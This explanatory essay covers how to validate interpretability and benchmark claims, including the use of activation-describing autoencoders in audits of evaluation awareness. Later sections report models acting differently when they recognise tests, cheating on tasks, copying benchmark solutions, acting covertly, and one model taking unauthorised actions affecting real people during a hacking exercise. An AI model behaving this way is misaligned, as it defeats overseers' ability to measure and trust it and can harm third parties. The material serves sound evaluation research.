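A holdout drawn from the same source as the development data tests whether an explanation fitted only the accidents of one sample, but not whether it applies elsewhere. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, similarly distinguish a theory's accuracy, which predictions about unseen data can support, from its scope, which needs support from predictions in a new context. They give the example of an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 cm long. Darwin predicted in 1862 that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must exist, and more than four decades passed before anyone found it.

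For the bank, applications set aside at random from last year's files are new examples. If the engineers developed the explanation on salaried applicants, applications from self-employed people are a new kind of example.

| Final test | What a pass supports | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New salaried applicants | The explanation holds for salaried applicants in general | The explanation fitted chance features of the development data |
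| Self-employed applicants | The explanation reaches beyond the cases that inspired it | The explanation may still hold for salaried applicants, but not more widely |

Chen (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The study concerns the kind of score that Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoder features, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a text fit a feature's description. Chen asked whether a simple rule could give the right answers without using the description or the text.

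A rule could use the marks alone to help tell the texts apart, because the software that built the test usually marked more words in texts where the feature was inactive (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active). One rule answers "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in its test. Another answers "yes" if the marks form a single unbroken stretch. Chen found both rules after examining features from GPT-2, then tested them without changing them on 500 new GPT-2 features. The table also includes 27 tests of features from Gemma, a different model. The scores give equal weight to texts where the feature was active and inactive, so guessing would score 0.5.

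| What gave the answers | GPT-2 features examined first | New GPT-2 features | Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the number of marks | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Rule based on one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

Both rules held up on 500 new GPT-2 features, so luck can't explain their success. On Gemma, the stretch rule did worse than the language models. The counting rule still did better than them, but the 27 tests were too few to show that its lead was real. Testing only the GPT-2 features would have strongly supported a finding about GPT-2 scores, but not about this kind of score in general.

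Interpretability researchers seldom test their findings on a new kind of model. According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit analyses study one model, often at a single stage of its training. Testing a circuit on thousands of new sentences does not make up for this, because every sentence goes through the same weights.

### Consulting a holdout more than once

Sometimes researchers can't afford a new final set for every revision. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout for this situation. The researcher can study the training data freely but must ask a program, called Thresholdout, about the holdout. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points:

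1. The researcher submits an explanation that gets 71% of the training cases right.
2. The program scores the explanation on the holdout and compares the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the holdout score is 70%, the gap will probably be below the threshold. The program then returns the training score, 71%, so the researcher learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
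4. If the holdout score is 55%, the gap is well above the threshold. The program returns the holdout score with noise added, perhaps 55.6%, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any person in it. Here the noise hides each holdout case's influence on the answers, so a researcher can't tailor an explanation to those cases.

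In the experiment with random labels, Dwork and colleagues found that Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to 4 points, because it returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and holdout scores is within the threshold. When they gave 20 attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

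The reusable holdout offers no useful guarantee for a final set of a few hundred prompts. In theory, the number of questions it can answer can grow exponentially with its size, provided that few of the explanations overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, points out that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. The constants in the proof are also large. Answering 100 questions to within 10 points, with a budget of 10 and a 5% chance of any error, would take a holdout of about 14 million cases by the proof's formula. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings that the proof doesn't cover.

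Another result in the same paper is more practical at that size. If a researcher has received only k yes-or-no answers from the holdout, those answers could have led to at most 2ᵏ different explanations, so the researcher can correct for 2ᵏ candidates. After five pass-or-fail answers there are at most 32, and the next explanation needs 66 right out of 100 to pass at the 5% level, instead of 59. More detailed answers require a much larger correction. If the researcher sees an exact score out of 100 each time, five scores could have led to at most about 10 billion explanations, and the next one needs 84 right.

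*The Generic Holdout* also suggests combining the two approaches by using adaptive methods to form hypotheses on an exploration set and a separate holdout to confirm them before publication. When a model takes little compute to run and the researcher can generate new prompts, making a fresh final set is usually easier than using any of these methods.

### Watching a test as it runs

Researchers also reuse data when they check a result repeatedly and stop once it looks good. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, produces confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest version divides the permitted chance of error, δ, over all possible sample sizes, giving less to each later one:

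δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. But allowing repeated checks makes the interval wider. After 2,000 cases, the 95% interval extends 7 points either side of the estimate, compared with 3 points for an interval of the same type that allows only one check.

A second version, which usually gives a much narrower interval, tests each possible value of the true score by betting against it. Suppose someone claims that an explanation's predictions are right only 50% of the time. The researcher starts with £1 and multiplies it by 1.25 after each correct prediction and by 0.75 after each wrong one. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Fourteen correct predictions in a row would bring the total to about £23, so the researcher could reject the claim and stop testing it. The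 real method adjusts the size of the bets as it goes and repeats the test for every other possible score, and the interval consists of the values that are not rejected.

Asiaee tested this on circuits for the sentences about Mary and John. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting method needed 102 samples to establish that patching recovered at least 90% of the clean result on average, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

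The method also lets a researcher search for failures without distorting the average. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the cases the claim covers, but early results suggest it often breaks the explanation. The researcher draws 70% of new cases in the usual proportions and 30% from a search that picks this kind half the time, so it makes up 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7% of the sample. To compensate, the researcher gives each of these cases a weight of 1/15.7, or about 0.06, when calculating the average.

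Guided searches can give valid estimates without being more efficient than random sampling. Asiaee compared ordinary random sampling with two guided searches, using five runs of each. Random sampling was the most efficient by median, both for showing that a poor explanation was poor and for certifying a good one. The main advantage of the weights is that a researcher who has already searched for counterexamples can still report a valid average.

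These intervals let the researcher decide when to stop and which cases to try, but unlike Thresholdout, they require the explanation to stay the same. An engineer who rewrites the explanation after a failure at case 200 must start again on new cases. Comparing many explanations also requires dividing δ among them.

### Writing the plan down first

A researcher who keeps the final set untouched can still change the metric or exclude data after seeing the results. An explanation that fails on accuracy might pass on correlation, or after the longest prompts are excluded. Pre-registration removes some of this freedom. Before seeing the results, the researcher publishes or timestamps a plan that states the hypothesis, the data, the metric and the result that would count as a failure.

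*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, explains why the threshold should be a number. From a claim such as "this head is an induction head" (one that continues repeated patterns), a sceptic can't tell whether the mechanism is real or a story fitted to noise. If a claim misses a threshold set in advance, its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper credits its thresholds with three of its most useful results, including the discovery that estimates of patch effects from a popular shortcut ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

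Mahale's study of circuit claims, *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports that both of its possible abstracts were drafted before the main run. A log recorded each departure from the plan and whether the decision came before or after the affected result.

Pre-registration still allows exploration. Chen found the two marking rules by exploring, labelled them as found after the fact, and then registered the test on new features. The paper marks which results are exploratory and which were pre-registered, so readers can weigh them differently. It also reports that three of its 19 main p-values no longer fall below 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons.

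A registered plan can still be bad. If the bank's engineers register a test that changes income and postcode together, they won't learn which one the model uses, even if they follow the plan exactly. Someone could also register several plans and report only the one that worked, so step 4 of the protocol still applies.

### Choosing and training for a score

The same problems affect the scores that companies use to compare AI systems. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranked models using these votes, but it let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

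Developers normally try several versions of a model, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose one as if it were a fresh measurement. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model to the leaderboard without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a difference of this size is ordinary chance variation. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

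Nobody outside the companies knows how the private versions scored, so the study can't measure how much choosing among them raised any published score. Its authors acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions. Another remedy would be to discard the votes used to choose a model and rank it only on votes cast afterwards.

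Developers can also train a model for the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The model really had become better at questions of this kind, so testing it on new ones would not show that the improvement was narrow, whereas testing it on a different kind of question would.

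Training against an explanation metric can be harder to detect. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper to inflate comprehensiveness scores. It learned to recognise damaged reviews from one set of texts, then raised the scores on a separate test set. Keeping the test reviews secret made no difference, because the wrapper relied on how the metric works and not on having seen those reviews.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

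A benchmark can have both kinds of fault at once. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model receives a problem's description and the project's code, then writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts had reviewed the original problems, and it became a standard measure of progress.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, because both were public. Many of the tests also rejected correct solutions.

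OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over up to 15 turns to check whether they had seen the problems in training. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recited both the fix and exact details of the description when given only a problem's ID. An AI agent has the same advantage when it explains a circuit whose published account it has memorised.

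To look for bad tests, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for o3, but the 82 faulty problems are at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all of these would score about 84% at most, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

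The two faults also interact. One problem's tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Exposure to the project had given the model the information it needed to pass an unfair test. A more capable model that had never seen the project could have written a good fix and still failed the tests.

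An untouched holdout of new, private problems would have kept models from learning the solutions in training. OpenAI now recommends privately written tasks, password protection for published ones, and marker strings that let developers filter benchmark files out of training data. These measures would not fix a test that requires a function name the problem doesn't mention. Even if the problem were secret, the test would reject correct solutions just as often, and models could no longer pass it by remembering the answer.

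Later events support this. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less exposure. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. In one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

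If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. Models can also find answers while they work. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. This can happen even with a new problem that wasn't in the training data, if its solution is left in the files.

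To find bad tests in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used a program to flag suspicious tasks, then had AI agents and five engineers examine each one. Benchmark authors could also submit several correct solutions written in different ways and check whether they all pass.

Explanation scores need the same treatment. The rules that Chen found work as well on new GPT-2 features as on old ones, because the same software adds the marks to both. A high score on held-out features would therefore not show that anyone had read the explanation. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best that a rule can achieve without the explanation, and checking that the score drops sharply when the explanations are shuffled between features. In a related test, a model predicted how strongly a feature would respond to each word of a text. After Chen rebuilt the texts so that a word's position gave no clue to the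 response, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real responses when the model read the right explanation, and 0.013 when it read a shuffled one.

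## Explanations used in audits of released models

When Chen shuffled explanations between features, the scores could fall because the software had recorded which words activated each feature. Auditors of a new model often have no such record. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. It did not blackmail him. The auditors wanted to know whether it had recognised the scenario as a test, because its good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, and the auditors had no record of any unwritten reasoning to check an explanation against.

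### Turning an activation into text and back

Anthropic investigated with natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. The copy of the model that describes an activation is the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from the description is the reconstructor. Training has three steps, and the last two repeat many times:

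1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. Both copies first train on these guesses, because without them the verbaliser writes nonsense.
2. The verbaliser describes new activations, and the reconstructor turns the descriptions back into numbers.
3. The verbaliser learns to favour descriptions that led to close reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error.

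*Cycle consistent activation oracles*, which presents an independent version of the method, compares it to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should produce something close to the original. Nobody has correct descriptions to train on, and this approach doesn't need them, but as a result training never checks whether a description is true.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

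FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools score about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

An explanation can have a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) and still make a false statement about the one thing an auditor cares about. Suppose the last word of a text accounts for 50% of the variation in the activations, the topic for 20%, and whether the model has recognised a test for 1%. The tool never captures the other 29%, and the model recognises a test half the time.

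| What the descriptions contain | FVE |
|---|---|
| Correct last word and topic, always right about the test | 0.71 |
| Correct last word and topic, no mention of a test | 0.70 |
| Correct last word and topic, always wrong about the test | 0.67 |

The formula penalizes a wrong statement four times as much as an omission, because the error is twice as large and the formula squares it. Even so, a tool that was always wrong about the test would score almost as well as one that was always right.

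### Looking for unspoken recognition of a test

To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each response and had the tool describe the activation at each. Another model, the grader, flagged a response if at least one of its descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

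In the blackmail test, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports flags on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The model never mentioned any suspicion in the coding tests. Ten of 16 evaluations had flag rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was in a test.

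These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a response. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of responses. If the error rate were one in 200, it would flag 22%. A small rise in false alarms on exam-like material could therefore account for much of a rate like 26%. The rule can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the tool detected them, partly because the 50 positions rarely fell on the short passage containing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

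They also changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely. They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. In all six evaluations they tried, the flags became more common when they added this direction to the activations and less common when they subtracted it. In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The flag rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

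These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing. The model may have concluded that it was being tested, or its activations may only reflect that the text read like an exam. Rewriting the chemistry question changes both, so that comparison can't distinguish between them. None of the three comparisons shows that recognizing a test affected what the model did.

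### Editing a description to test it

The reconstructor allows a more direct test. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

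The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. Odd answers then became more common, and the edit had a larger effect than a random direction did.

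The description seems to have captured information that the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A random direction is also a weak control, as Eftekharizadeh's experiments with scrambled labels showed. A better control would be to change an equally prominent but irrelevant word in the description. The same method could test the blackmail case, by editing the description to say that the situation is real and measuring whether the model behaves differently.

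In the most convincing case, the researchers also found evidence outside the tool. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

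### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that the Opus 4.6 tool made about such texts. Haiku judged about 64% of claims about a text's theme true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

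The share of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to identify individual errors. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single details. Repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because one tool generated all the descriptions and may repeat the same mistake.

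None of these error rates covers claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most to auditors.

### Carthage must be destroyed

The tool is first trained to imitate Claude's guesses, so its later descriptions could repeat Claude's assumptions about what models think. Outside researchers tested for this by training tools for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one tool, they corrupted the guesses by adding to each one a statement that Carthage must be destroyed.

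The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reconstruction training. The researchers then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the guesses, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. By the end of training, only two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither praised it.

This is reassuring, but the sentence was unusually easy to remove. It was the same in every description, so it gave the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, and it used up some of the 150 word fragments allowed in each. A false statement that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor. If the tool wrote "Portugal" for every text about Peru and "Japan" for every text about Kenya, the reconstructor could learn to read "Portugal" as Peru and "Japan" as Kenya.

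The third experiment tested false starting descriptions directly. The researchers told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false, then trained as before:

| Starting guesses | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the start | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two tools had nearly the same FVE, although one made true claims about ten times as often. Training also made the normal tool less truthful. The FVEs were similar partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and the last word matters most. A tool that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

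The experiment used a small model and only a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for that model, and even the normal tool was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often the Opus tool is wrong. But it does show that an auditor can't infer truthfulness from FVE, since 0.68 and 0.70 are both within the range that Anthropic reported for its own tools.

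### Penalising false details

An obvious remedy is to reward the verbaliser for being right. In an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, another researcher added a second reward equal to the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also appeared in the original text. A description that mentioned "Jake" and "17" would score 0.5 if the text contained "Jake" but not "17". Over 800 training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419).

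The verbaliser isn't given the text, so it has to get the right name from the activation, which makes the improvement meaningful. But the reward doesn't measure whether the description's claims about Jake are true, and it doesn't apply to a claim such as "the model suspects a test", because no text contains the answer. People might trust a tool trained this way more because it gets names right, even if it is no more accurate about reasoning.

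Descriptions from any such tool should also be compared with descriptions written from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their tests of what the descriptions contain. Other researchers found that a method without access to the model's internals could do well on a benchmark for tools of this kind. High scores on such tests therefore don't show that a tool revealed anything a reader of the text would have missed.

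### Guessing the cause without the tool

Karvonen and colleagues used a guessing test to make a similar comparison for Anthropic's four published case studies. The table shows in how many of ten attempts each of the two older Claude models guessed the published cause first or among its first three guesses.

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
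|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Faulty translated training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Planned the rhyme in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | Memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

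The test somewhat favours a model that guesses without access to the activations. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and deciding which features of a strange conversation to describe is part of finding the cause. Even so, Anthropic chose to publish these examples, and a model without that access could usually suggest the cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend the tool as a way to propose hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. They argue that early in an audit, nobody knows what to ask. An unprompted mention of Russian is also better evidence than a yes when someone asks whether the model was thinking of Russian. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a tool could help with scanning many transcripts or finding a planted quirk. In an auditing game on a model with a hidden motive, auditors without training data succeeded 12% to 15%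 of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. But Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could explain most strange behaviours roughly correctly within 10 to 100 guesses.

If the defence is right, auditors with the tool will find confirmed causes sooner. To test this, researchers could collect strange behaviours before anyone knows their causes and divide them at random among three groups of auditors. One group would get the tool, another a list of guesses from a capable model, and the third descriptions of activations from unrelated conversations. Every group would have the same budget for follow-up experiments. The defence would fail if the first group confirmed no more causes than the second. If the third group did as well as the first, the tool's descriptions would be helping only by prompting auditors to think of more ideas.

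The budget should include the computation the tool uses, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Applying it to every position is impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, which real audits often involve. The tool gave no help in the CHIVE experiments, but they don't settle whether it is useful, because they tested whether it could identify the right cause from a proposed change, not whether it could suggest one.

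### What developers claim in system cards

Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 report using interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model was reasoning about its grader, and usually include caveats about how far to trust the tools.

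Claims about chains of thought are hedged too. In 2025 Anthropic said that it lacked viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 adds that Anthropic had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. Avoiding this training removes one pressure on the model to write reasoning that merely looks good, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is faithful.

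For the newest card, which covers Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript for evidence that the model recognized a test, and a judge scored that evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect this recognition to a specific choice by the model. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

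That definition is causal, but a judge who only reads descriptions of activations has evidence of an association. cheema mainly objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related problem with an earlier card, whose evaluators came largely from the same family as the model. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

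Anthropic acknowledges part of the uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, but had little independent evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's document, without the wider access that the company has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

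### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural score mixes two kinds of run. If a model recognises the test in a share r of runs, then:

observed rate of misconduct = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose auditors see misconduct in 4% of all runs, and the model recognises the test in 80% of all runs and always behaves well when it does. Its misconduct rate in the remaining runs is 4% / 0.2 = 20%. If real use seldom resembles a test, 20% is the better forecast of misconduct in real use.

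Changing what the model can infer is a better method than sorting the runs and comparing them, because the most tempting scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

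peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from one task and one wording. Announcing a test may also work as a warning, which a suspicion would not. But Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the other traps in peralice's benchmark, and it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flaw it could exploit. A low score on traps alone would have given the wrong impression.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle to solve. By contrast, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark called some of Apollo's scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still acted covertly. Auditors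 therefore can't correct a score by assuming that recognising a test always makes a model look safer.

Capability scores have the same problem, but it is sometimes easier to fix. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. In a revised system card, Anthropic identified 11 questions that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways, and reran those questions with the leaks blocked. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

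Blocking a leaked answer is much simpler than removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or recognition of the test.

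Auditors could help settle this by rerunning the newer models with their recognition of tests suppressed. If misconduct returned, training alone could not explain the improvement. If it didn't, the auditors would still have to show that the suppression had worked, using the same tools whose descriptions they can't yet verify.
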